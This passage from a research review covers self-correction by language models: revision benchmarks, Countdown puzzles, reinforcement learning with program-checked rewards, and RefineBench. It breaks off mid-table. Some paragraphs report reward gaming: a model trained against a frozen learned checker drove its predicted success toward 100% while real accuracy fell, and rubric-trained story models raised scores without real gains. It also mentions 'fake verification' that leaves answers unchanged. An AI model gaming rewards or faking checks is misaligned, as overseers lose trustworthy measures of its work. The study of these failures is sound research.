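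The pattern also did not hold for every model. Ease of checking correlated significantly with the gain for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.68), DeepSeek V3.1 (0.47) and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (0.43), but not for Mistral Large (0.26) or Gemini 3 Pro (0.13). Stav and colleagues point out that averages over models tend to correlate more strongly than individual results do. The individual results are also noisy. If the roughly 900 questions were spread evenly across tasks, each task had about 39, so one changed answer would move a model's gain on that task by 2.6 points.

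The ratings are uncertain because both judges are language models. The judges agreed closely (0.86 on ease of checking), but they may share misconceptions. They also rated tasks relative to one another, so a high score doesn't mean a task is strictly verifiable. Object counting, for example, scored 70 even though the only way to confirm a count is to count again.

### What the first prompts left out

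Part of the gain on *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* may have come from reasoning that the first prompts discouraged. The first prompt for short-answer questions instructed the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine" and give the exact word or number requested, while the revision prompt allowed it to think step by step. The multiple-choice prompts differed in the same way. A model that answered immediately and then worked through the problem would improve even if it learned nothing from its first answer.

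The pattern of gains fits this explanation, because revision tended to help most on tasks where extra reasoning helps most. Kazemi and colleagues found that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, beat GPT-4o by wide margins on counting, planning and arithmetic, but by little or nothing on humour, sarcasm and causation. Ranking the 23 tasks by o3-mini's lead gives a correlation of about 0.57 with the gains from revision, nearly as high as the correlation between ease of checking and those gains. Gemini 3 Pro, which already reasons before it answers, gained least.

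On Humanity's Last Exam, the first prompt did ask for step-by-step reasoning. All five models still improved by 1 to 7 points, but only the gains of DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite were statistically significant.

The formula prompts differed less. The first prompt explained when a clause holds and asked for an assignment that satisfies every clause. Only the revision prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one, look for missing variables and write out its work. A fairer first prompt would have asked the model to do this before answering.

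Stav and colleagues anticipated the objection. They write that they checked their prompts for fairness, and that the revision prompts added no task information, hidden labels, outside feedback or constraints that the first prompts lacked. This is true for the formulas, unlike the required-words test, where the first prompt never asked for all the words. But to get the best possible initial response, the first prompt must also include the same instructions as the revision prompt, including any method for checking the answer.

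They also argue that using different prompts for different tests doesn't matter, because they compare each test only with itself. That is true for the gain on any one test, but not for the difference between tests in spoiled answers. The model could confirm its answer and stop on formulas, but on *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* it had to write a new solution even when it found no errors in its first one, which gave it another chance to go wrong.

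Asking a model to check an arbitrary answer instead of its own would show how much its own first answer matters. In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, Wu and Yao (2025) gave models an arbitrary answer to check before solving each problem, such as "1" for every mathematics question. Across eight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, this beat ordinary step-by-step prompting while using roughly 20% to 50% more output tokens. The improvement can't come from correcting an earlier answer, because the model hasn't given one yet. Wu and Yao suggest that the check draws the model's attention to conditions in the question that it would otherwise overlook.

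In the formula test, researchers could replace the model's first answer with a random assignment and keep the revision prompt unchanged. If the final score stayed the same, the clause-by-clause instructions would explain the gain. If the score fell, the first answer must have been useful.

### Revision or a second attempt

Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with extra samples using the same amount of compute, and they leave this to future work. If p is the share of this test solved at the first attempt, the earlier calculation for repeated sampling gives a rough limit of 1 − (1 − p)² on the share solved in two attempts with a perfect checker.

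| Model | After revision | Two attempts and a perfect checker, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.7% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 99.9% |

Revision came close to this limit for every model and clearly exceeded it for Mistral Large, which is a good result because the models had no perfect checker. But a revision that writes out a check of 40 clauses may take much more computation than a second attempt, which would give revision an unfair advantage in this comparison. Anyone with a real formula to solve would do better to use a solving program.

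### How the earlier failures look now

The formula results are the clearest evidence so far that models can carry out an easy check on their own answers and use the result. They are consistent with the survey by Kamoi and colleagues, who expected self-correction to work on tasks of this kind. But they limit what we can conclude from GPT-4's failures to check its own answers, as Gemini 1.5 Pro's success with Blocksworld plans already had. In both the formula and Blocksworld tests, newer models received detailed instructions for the check and kept nearly all their right answers.

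The prompt's wording may also have helped. It described the assignment as a proposed solution and the model as a sceptical verifier, without mentioning that the model had written the assignment. Tsui found that models reject errors more readily when the errors seem to come from someone else, as did Chen and colleagues.

The evidence against the negative findings on general reasoning is weaker. Huang and colleagues used first prompts meant to get the best answer, and found that revision without an answer key made mathematics and commonsense answers worse. Most of the improvement on *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* came with first prompts that were not meant to get the best answer. The newer models avoided the steep losses of 2023, but two of the five still scored lower after revising their answers to the multiple-choice questions.

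### Deciding when to revise

In September 2026, Zhang examined how a user without a reliable check can decide when revision is worth the risk. This was the same study of open models that found mixed results on grade-school mathematics. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, and in 9 of 26 cases on questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations.

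Zhang then trained small statistical models, called gates, to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. A gate uses signals such as the model's confidence in its answer, the answer's length and whether it has the right format. Because the gate runs before a revision is written, it can also save the computation needed to write one. The table shows three of the results.

| Model and task | First answer | Always revise | Revise when the gate advises it |
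|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, reading | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, causation | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

On the reading questions, revision was harmful without the gate and useful with it. On mathematics, almost all the improvement came from revision itself. On causation, the gate blocked revision that would have gained nearly 28 points. Overall, gates beat both never revising and always revising in 19 of 25 cases on the reading questions, but in only 5 of 28 on mathematics and 5 of 25 on causation. The median improvement over the first answer was half a point or less on each task.

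The wording of the revision prompt also affected accuracy. Zhang tried five versions on the reading questions with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least. Stronger encouragement to change the answer produced more corrections but even more new errors.

Zhang describes the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every gate was tested on questions it hadn't been trained on. A gate also has to learn from questions with known answers, so it can't help with a new kind of task until somebody has collected such questions for that task.

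## Countdown and models trained on checkable answers

Newer models check their own answers much better than GPT-4 did in 2023, probably in part because developers now train them on tasks that a program can mark. Researchers often study this kind of training with Countdown, a number puzzle much like the Game of 24. Small models that could solve almost no Countdown puzzles have learned to solve about 60% of them this way. During training they also began to check their results and abandon failed attempts, although the training didn't reward either habit.

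### The puzzle and its size

Countdown comes from a television game show. The player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target, which changes from puzzle to puzzle. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Some experiments require the player to use every number, while others don't.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, use a version called ChainSearch. It has six numbers and a target between 100 and 999, allows leftovers, and permits only positive whole numbers along the way. They count the ways to combine all six numbers as

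6! × 42 × 4⁵ = 30,965,760

Six Countdown numbers can be arranged in 720 orders, with 42 ways to place the brackets and 1,024 choices of operations. That gives about 31 million combinations, roughly 4,000 times the 7,680 in the Game of 24. Expressions that leave some numbers out add roughly 2.7 million more. Many of these combinations are equivalent or break a rule, and a computer can still try them all. Checking an answer takes only slightly more work than in the Game of 24, with at most five operations instead of three.

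Judging a partial solution does get harder, as an example from the same paper shows. The numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. The printed solution first multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450, abandons that branch, and then finds 10 × 50 − 75. Nwadike and colleagues say the target can't be reached from the abandoned position, but 450 − 50 ÷ (3 − 10 ÷ 10) is 425, with a positive whole number at every step. That expression is easy to overlook, even though anyone can check it in a few seconds.

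### Training with a program as the marker

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and a training algorithm makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) gives a typical scoring rule for Countdown. An expression earns the full reward only if it is well formed, uses exactly the given numbers and equals the target. A program can check this using only the puzzle, so researchers can generate as many puzzles as they like without solving them.

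One round of training works like this:

1. The model writes several attempts at a puzzle, each with some reasoning and a final expression.
2. The program marks each expression.
3. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of the better attempts becomes more probable and the text of the worse ones less probable.
4. The adjusted model moves on to new puzzles.

A common algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same puzzle. If r is an attempt's reward, its weight in the adjustment is

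A = (r − mean reward) ÷ (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose two of eight attempts pass and earn 1, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. This kind of training therefore needs a model that succeeds at least occasionally. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) had this problem with full-size Sudoku in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, where the reward stayed at 0.1, the reward for a wrong answer in the right format.

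The reward applies to the whole attempt, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful search. If checking becomes more common, this is presumably because attempts that include checking succeed more often.

Developers also train models on mathematics problems in this way and call the rewards "verifiable", but that marking usually needs reference answers.

A checker that can't be fooled matters even more in training than in a revision loop, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, Han, Hu and Liu (2026) trained a small model on the Game of 24 using a second network that predicted the checking program's verdict. When they stopped updating the second network, its predicted chance of success rose towards 100% while the share of puzzles the model solved fell to 0.5%.

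When the program itself checks the answers, the method works even on very small models. Han and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 45.1% to 60.9% on Countdown and from 28.0% to 46.7% on the Game of 24. In 2023, GPT-4 had solved 4% to 7% of a harder selection of Game of 24 puzzles, but it had not been trained specifically on that game.

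### What checking and backtracking look like

Take 25, 30, 3 and 4 again, with a target of 32 and a rule that every number must appear. A model's reasoning might run:

25 + 3 = 28 and 28 + 4 = 32, but that leaves out 30. A second attempt gives 30 − 25 = 5, 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 × 4 = 32, which uses all four numbers.

The second sentence checks the attempt against the rules, and the third backtracks to the start. The last sentence is another check, which passes and ends the search.

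The check can be incomplete here too. *SkillFactory* (2025), which describes a method for teaching such habits, includes a prompt for a model to reflect on a finished Countdown answer. The prompt's worked examples only recalculate the answer's value, without checking that it uses the right numbers. One example correctly rejects (22 − 8) × 38 as a way to make 214, because it equals 532, but a model that copied the examples closely would accept 25 + 3 + 4 in the puzzle above.

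### Whether the habits appear without a reward

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on Countdown for 250 steps. They rewarded only correct answers (0.9) and the right format (0.1). Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Another language model counted the checks and backtracks in the reasoning, and both became more frequent. At step 40 the model was still listing combinations mechanically, but by step 120 it was writing remarks such as "Again no luck" and proposing a different approach.

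The habits and the accuracy rose together, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other. The starting model also matters a great deal. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) reports that, after the same training, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% on Countdown, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model of the same size, reached only 30%. Cai and colleagues mention one proposed explanation, that Qwen already used words such as "wait" and "verify" before the training. They think reinforcement learning is generally more likely to amplify habits a model already has than to create new ones.

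Kim and colleagues came closer to a causal test by changing the models' habits before reinforcement learning. They trained some copies of a model on correct solutions written as a discussion between several speakers, who question and contradict one another, and other copies on correct solutions to the same problems written as a monologue. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the Qwen copies trained on discussions scored about 38%, and those trained on monologues scored 28%. For Llama, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and about 18%. The style of reasoning therefore affected how fast the models learned. But discussions differ from monologues in more than their checks, and a Qwen model without this initial training eventually caught up with the one trained on discussions.

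The habits a model develops without being taught them can also be crude. When Cai and colleagues trained Qwen on Countdown with no preparation, it sometimes tried to correct itself, but it often redid the whole calculation instead of finding the mistake.

### How much backtracking helps

Cai and colleagues also controlled the amount of backtracking directly. A search program solved Countdown puzzles and wrote out each solution with a fixed number of detours, from none to three. In each detour, the solution enters a wrong branch, returns to the last good position and continues from there. The researchers trained models to imitate these solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of new puzzles each model solved in one attempt.

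| Detours per example | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 | 35.2 |
| One | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 47.6 |
| Two | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 | 32.1 |
| Three | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 | 29.3 |

One detour was best for all four models, and three detours were worse than none for three of them. This is likely because a model that imitates detours learns to make mistakes as well as to correct them. The best number of detours also depended on the task. It was zero for an easier puzzle about patterns in a row of cells, and five or more for Sudoku.

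The exact figures deserve some caution, because the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did worse than the 3-billion-parameter one in every row. The Sudoku results were even more erratic. The smaller model scored 14.4% after examples with no detours, zero after examples with one, 28.9% with five and zero again with ten. The advantage of one detour over none on Countdown is much harder to attribute to chance, since all four models showed it, by between 12 and 31 points.

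In a related experiment, Cai and colleagues used a model's own short solutions as the preparatory examples, and wrong solutions helped about as much as right ones on most tasks. When they paired each solution with the wrong puzzle, training almost stopped working. The models apparently learned from the examples how to work on the puzzle they were given, and training with the program's marks could then improve that method.

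*Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) describes a more explicit method, in which a model learns to write a special marker when it should return to an earlier position. This raised Countdown accuracy by about 40% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and over 30% for one with 3 billion, compared with ordinary training on solutions. Much of the gain remained when the search program ignored the marker and never went back. The paper's explanation is that learning when to write the marker also teaches the model to assess its position, which helps it choose among candidate solutions.

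### Whether a check changes the answer

A model can write "let me check" without changing its answer, as it did in most of the reflections that Kang and colleagues found in mathematics solutions. Checks matter more in Countdown, because most of them come before the model has an answer. Each time a result doesn't match the target, the model tries again.

The number of written checks is also an unreliable measure of how much a model checks. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* describes how Qwen at first wrote comments such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training, it tried one expression after another without comment and stopped at the right one. To stop there, it must still have been comparing each result with the target in some way.

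Kim and colleagues tested the effect of such habits by changing the internal activity of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, while it solved 1,024 Countdown puzzles. They found a pattern of activity that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it at every token. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the model wrote about six more explicit checks and one more backtrack per solution. Weakening the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

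The extra checks probably explain only a small part of that gain. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, the effect through checking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target was 0.066, and the remaining direct effect was 0.228, so the model attributes about a fifth of the improvement to these three habits together. Perhaps the change also led the language model to try more varied combinations, which would help on this kind of puzzle however well it checked them.

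Nwadike and colleagues tried to act on correctness itself. They trained a tiny model with 3 million parameters to imitate ChainSearch solutions, and it solved 71% of new puzzles. A simple statistical test of its internal activity could tell successful solutions from failed ones well before the end, and near the end it ranked a success above a failure about 94% of the time. But when the researchers pushed the activity in the direction associated with success, the results hardly changed. In one of the better settings, this corrected five of 256 answers and spoiled three. So a model can contain information about whether its reasoning is on track without that information being a lever for improving it. (Near the end, the information may also reflect little more than the result that the model has just written down.)

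### Training a model to judge its own answers

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, directly rewarded models for checking their own solutions to mathematics problems. They trained one copy of each model with rewards for solving the problems. Another copy also wrote solutions, but earned rewards only for correctly judging whether they were right. The researchers balanced the judging examples so that half of the solutions were right and a model could not score well by always giving the same verdict.

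The first two columns of results show average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems. The other columns show how often each model correctly judged solutions written by a different model.

| Qwen2.5 model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
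| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to judge teaches a model to solve, but not the reverse. The figures for the two smaller models support the claim that learning to solve doesn't teach judging. For the largest model, however, training to solve improved judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as training to judge did, so the asymmetry may not hold for larger models.

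Training to solve improved the smallest model only slightly, so training to judge could beat it with a small gain. With a vote over several answers, that model got 52.2% on a set of 500 competition problems before any training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. The clearer benefit was shorter output. The largest model needed about a quarter as many tokens after learning to judge as after learning to solve, for nearly the same accuracy. Chen and colleagues think it wrote less of what they call fake verification, meaning checks that have little effect on the answer.

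To test whether the models had learned to actually check their work, they took reasoning on 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes, and asked models to continue from there. The model trained to judge recovered much more often than the original model, while the one trained to solve recovered only slightly more often. After the smallest model was trained to judge, counting its verdicts alongside its votes raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.4 points on three of four problem sets. After it was trained to solve, adding the verdicts mostly made no difference or lowered accuracy.

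Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the best average solving scores, at 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three model sizes. These scores were 1 to 2.5 points higher than with training to solve alone, but the judging phases required extra computation.

Practising judging may help a model with solving partly because judging an answer to a mathematics problem usually means working the problem out again. On Countdown, a model can check an expression with a few operations and learn nothing about how to find one, so the benefit might be smaller. But a program could mark the model's verdicts on Countdown without the reference answers that Chen and colleagues needed.

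### A reasoning model interrupted by a program

A program may still check a model's work better than the model does, even after the model has learned to check itself. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) compared self-checking with checking by a program on the Game of 24, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model.

Their system checks the reasoning as the model writes it, without pausing the model. At regular intervals, a copy of the model extracts the current state of the solution, and a program checks this state against the rules. If the program finds a violation, the system deletes everything written since that point, inserts a description of the error and lets the model continue. After five corrections, the system returns "No solution", so a wrong answer should get through only if the copy extracts the state incorrectly.

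In the comparison methods, the model finishes its answer before either a critic model or the program judges it. If the answer is rejected, the model tries again. The last column gives total tokens as a share of the tokens used for one ordinary answer.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Up to four attempts, judged by a critic model | 96.1% | 116% |
| One attempt, interrupted by the program | 97.2% | 62% |
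| Up to two attempts, judged by the program | 98.5% | 104% |
| Up to four attempts, judged by the program | 99.5% | 106% |
| Up to four attempts, interrupted and judged by the program | 99.5% | 69% |

With four attempts, replacing the critic model with the program cut failures from 3.9% to 0.5%. Interrupting the reasoning didn't improve accuracy further, but it cut token use by about a third. Bhat and colleagues suggest that such reductions come from steering the model away from repetitive or fruitless reasoning. Interruption improved accuracy more on tasks where the program couldn't fully check the final answer. On questions about mazes, for example, the score with up to four attempts rose from 88.8% to 97.9%.

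### Scores without tools

The token counts also allow an estimate of the Qwen3 model's unaided score on the Game of 24. Allowing a second attempt after a failure added only 3.8% to the total token count. If a second attempt is at least as long as an average first one, no more than 3.8% of the first answers failed, and the model solved at least 96% of the puzzles unaided. Bhat and colleagues also report that the interrupted version beat the ordinary answer on every task, so the unaided score was below 97.2%. With the critic model's reviews, the score was 96.1%, so the reviews added little or nothing.

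Three years earlier, GPT-4 had needed a tree search to reach 74% on the selection of these puzzles it was tested on. A mid-sized open model now scores higher with a single answer, searching within its own reasoning.

Scores on Countdown are lower, although the different rules and numbers make them hard to compare.

| Model | Training on Countdown | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 0.4% |
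| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025 | None reported | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B (Kim and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | about 58% |
| GPT-2 (Han and colleagues) | Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B (Cai and colleagues) | Examples with one detour, then reinforcement learning | 69.7% |

The score for QwQ-32B probably understates what it can do. Cai and colleagues limited it to about 8,000 tokens, which may have cut off many of its searches. It also scored zero on their Sudoku puzzles, where the marking program rejected any grid with commas between the digits. The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than QwQ-32B. GPT-2's score is more surprising, because it shows how much a reliable marker can help a very weak model on one narrow task.

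### An easy check that acts during training

A revision loop checks the model's answers while the model is in use. In reinforcement learning, a program instead checks thousands of attempts during training, and the model later solves new puzzles without the program. Its corrections are then intrinsic by the usual definition, but it may have learned to make them only because a program could check its training attempts.

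Training could also explain some of the evidence from newer models. Stav and colleagues found that revision helped more on tasks whose answers are easier to check, and took this as a sign that the check helps the model while it revises. But these tasks are also the easiest to use in training. If developers trained their models on many of them, the models could have become good at revising those answers through practice, which would produce the same correlation. Song and colleagues' test also suggests that training matters, because two Llama models differed greatly at filtering their Sudoku answers.

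Math word problems could help separate the two explanations, because developers can train models heavily on them, but the models can't easily check their answers at the time of use. If practice matters most, heavily trained models should revise these answers about as well as they revise Countdown expressions. If being able to check answers at the time of use matters most, models should still revise Countdown expressions clearly better, even after equal amounts of training on both tasks. A controlled experiment would train copies of one model on each kind of task and compare how many wrong answers each copy corrected and how many right answers it made wrong.

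## Open-ended answers and how far the results carry over

Programs can't mark most of what people ask language models to write, such as essays, legal opinions or plans for experiments. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 34 models could improve such answers, using 1,000 hard problems in 11 domains. Each model wrote an answer and could then revise it up to four times. Without help, even the best models barely improved their answers. When a prompt listed what was missing, several models revised nearly all their answers well enough to pass.

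### Revision with and without feedback

The problems include essay questions from South Korean universities, questions from the California bar exam, and expert-level questions in the sciences. Nearly half are in mathematics and statistics, 19% are in the humanities and social sciences, and 14% are in law. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, such as whether the answer gives a specific counterexample instead of a vague claim. GPT-4.1 marks every item, and an answer passes only if it meets them all.

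In the unaided condition, the model is prompted to keep refining its answer, or to stop if it finds nothing to improve. In the guided condition, the prompt lists the items the last answer missed, reworded as requirements. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

| Model | First answer | Last answer, unaided | Last answer, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |
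| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |

No model gained more than 2.6 points unaided. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can act on good feedback but struggle to work out for themselves what needs fixing. Kamoi and colleagues reached the same view from earlier experiments.

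A further test suggests that much of the contrast comes instead from whether the models knew the criteria. Lee and colleagues showed two models the whole checklist, without saying which items their answers had missed. After one revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 70.7% and Llama 3.1 70B from 4.7% to 45.0%. With a list of the missed items instead, they reached 76.4% and 43.2%, so knowing which criteria the answer had failed added little in the first revision. It mattered more in later revisions. By the last answer, Gemini reached 75.8% with the full checklist and 94.7% with the missed items.

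This means the models could check an answer against a list of requirements fairly well once they had the list. They did badly without it because the task didn't include the requirements. The required-words experiment had a similar flaw, since its first prompt never asked for all the words. Putting the checklist in the first prompt would show how much of the gain with guidance depends on revision.

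The guided feedback showed a model its mistakes, but it also revealed part of the correct answer. For most problems, Lee and colleagues had language models draft the checklist from a reference answer and told them to ask about specific knowledge and intermediate conclusions. Models given only half of the checklist items fixed those and mostly kept missing the others.

The guided scores also do not rank models by how well they use feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) points out that comparisons like this one do not show whether the differences between models would remain if every model started from the same draft and received the same complete feedback.

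### What a checklist misses

RefineBench's main score, the share of problems passed, can rise while answers get worse on average. After revising unaided, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 1.8 percentage points more problems, but the average share of checklist items it met fell from 72.5% to 71.4%. This average fell for 21 of the 34 models, including GPT-4.1, which dropped from 67.9% to 64.2%.

GPT-5's scores also look odd, because it passed almost as many problems as Gemini at the first attempt but met only 53.4% of the items. Lee and colleagues limited output to 10,000 tokens, so perhaps many of its answers were either complete or cut off. Cut-off answers could also explain why GPT-5 reached only 79% with guidance.

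GPT-4.1's marking is fairly reliable on single items but less so on whole answers. It agreed with human experts on 90% of items, so if its errors were independent, it would mark all ten items of a typical checklist correctly only 35% of the time. Its errors probably cluster, so the true figure may be higher, but the unaided gain of 1.8 points is only 18 problems, few enough that marking errors could matter. GPT-4.1 also supplied the feedback in the guided setting and then marked the revised answers. If it wrongly failed an item, a model could pass by rewriting the answer to suit GPT-4.1's misreading.

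Six experts with doctorates judged 96.1% of 854 sampled items appropriate. That is weak evidence about whether the lists were complete. An essay could meet every item and still be dull, and a strong essay that argues differently from the reference answer might miss several.

Checklists become less trustworthy when a model trains on them. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories, using its score on a fixed list of criteria as the reward. The scores rose almost to the maximum, but a stronger model that compared the stories with the untrained model's found no consistent improvement during training. Models trained to satisfy programs that check whether instructions were followed had behaved in much the same way.

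### Why results on puzzles may overstate the case

Sceptics can point to several features of verifiable tasks that make revision look better than it would elsewhere. One is a clear stopping point. A model can stop once it has confirmed that every clause of a formula is satisfied, and that check takes very little computation. An essay has no such point, because a writer can nearly always find something to change. In a legal analysis, a model can confirm that it has answered each question asked, but not that it has noticed every issue the facts raise. A research plan can be fully tested only by carrying it out, which may take months. In RefineBench, models typically stopped at the third or fourth answer, when even the best was failing more than two-thirds of the problems.

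An easy check also protects right answers. The models studied by Stav and colleagues kept nearly all their right answers on logical formulas. But a model that revises an essay, a legal analysis or a research plan may rewrite all of it, and a repair in one part can weaken another. Between DeepSeek-R1's second and third answers in RefineBench, about 19% of all checklist items went from met to missed, and only 8% went the other way. Madaan and colleagues saw a milder form of this when models invented acronyms, where one quality could improve while another declined. They had the model score each version on several qualities and used the scores to choose the output, which helps only if the scores are reliable.

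Many verifiable tasks have a large number of acceptable answers. A formula may have hundreds of solutions, so a revision can succeed in many ways. This advantage carries over to essays, since there are far more ways to write a good essay than to satisfy a formula. It carries over less well to legal analysis, where the wording can vary but the relevant rules are often fixed. A research plan can also take many acceptable forms, but many flawed plans look acceptable too.

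Finally, success on a puzzle is all or nothing. One repeated digit proves that a Sudoku grid is wrong, and a grid with no faults needs no further work. Essays are good or bad by degrees, and a strong passage may make up for a weak one. In legal analyses and research plans, some faults matter much more than others. An awkward paragraph does little harm, but a missed filing deadline can lose a case and a badly chosen control group can ruin an experiment.

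Revision can also help more on open-ended tasks because their answers can be partly right. Fixing two of an essay's five faults improves it, whereas a Sudoku grid with three faults left is still wrong. All-or-nothing scores may therefore understate how much revision helps with an essay. In RefineBench, though, most models still gain little or nothing from revision when scored by the share of checklist items met.

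The legal questions are a partial exception to the sceptical argument. Unaided revision raised Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate in law by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0, or about 11 and 7 of the 142 problems. The same models gained little on mathematics and statistics, and GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. A bar exam answer has to cover many legal issues, with an average of 13 checklist items per question, so a model rereading its draft may notice one it left out. Finding a missing issue is like finding a missing word, except that the model has to supply the list from its knowledge of the law.

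### Judging tone, harm and style

A common reply to the sceptics is that models judge some open-ended qualities better than they judge reasoning. Researchers often use language models to evaluate dialogue and summaries, and Kamoi and colleagues take this as a sign that reasonable feedback is available for those tasks. They encourage more experiments on such tasks, since most work on self-correction has been on mathematics and code. They also consider it reasonable to study whether models can detect harmful text.

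The dialogue results in Self-Refine are the best-known support for this view. Even apart from the poor first prompt, GPT-4's rise from 25.4% to 74.6% overstates the improvement. Both figures come from direct comparisons between the draft and the revision, so they add up to 100%, and a revision that was no better would have scored 50%. GPT-4's revisions scored about 25 points above that, which is half the published gain.

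Madaan and colleagues compared revision with extra sampling by having ChatGPT write four drafts without feedback. Human judges preferred the revised output to all four, which rules out the simplest explanation, that revision won only because it involved more attempts. But if all the drafts used the same bad first prompt, writing more of them wouldn't make up for it.

Another of their tests suggests that the model sometimes learned what the task was from the feedback. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback and zero with none. A model that can do the task at all would be unlikely to score zero without feedback unless the other prompts misdescribed the task, as some of the first prompt's worked examples did. Feedback made much less difference for acronyms, where the model scored 56.4% with specific feedback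 and 48.0% with none.

More recent evidence suggests that revising can make judgements of tone worse. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, asked five models to read 908 film reviews and guess the rating from 1 to 10 that each reviewer had given. All five became less accurate when they were shown their guesses and allowed to change them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most accurate at first, but its typical error rose from 1.26 points to 1.43. On multiple-choice mathematics, revision changed each model's accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points.

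People who did the same tasks improved on both. On the film reviews, the average person's typical error fell from 1.56 points to 1.41, which only brought them level with the models. But the three best annotators started about as accurate as Claude and also improved, so lower initial accuracy doesn't explain the whole difference between people and models.

Tao and colleagues argue that revision without outside information can't reduce a model's uncertainty about the right answer. This is too strong as a general rule, because the solutions to a formula follow from its text and models found more of them by revising. The argument is more convincing for the film ratings, because a review doesn't fully determine the number its writer chose, and rereading may only pull the model towards the ratings it gives by default. Guessing a stranger's rating is quite different from noticing that one's own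 email sounds rude, so the film result doesn't rule out useful self-correction of tone.

Fiction is a harder case for the sceptics. Motwani and colleagues had each of two small models write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair and pick the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, compared the chosen story with ones the small model had written in a single attempt. The chosen story won more than half the time, even when the small model had only two to choose from. Its advantage grew with the number of stories and the size of the model. So there is a generation-verification gap in story writing, at least as judged by GPT-5.2.

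Choosing among several stories is still generate-and-rank, and a model may find it easier to say which of two stories is better than to say what is wrong with one. A revision loop could use this by comparing each new version with the old one and keeping whichever the model prefers. This would give good answers some of the protection that an easy check provides.

### Whether training on checkable answers helps with open-ended work

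A model that learns to reason carefully about mathematics, where answers are easy to check, might also become better at answering open-ended requests. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), who are not the VerifierBench team, tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* They trained copies of one 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, using mathematics problems for some copies and ordinary chat requests for others. The reward came either from a program that compared the final answer with a reference answer or from a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score a whole response.

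MATH500 in the table is a set of competition math problems. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare the tested model's answers to open-ended requests with another model's answers.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
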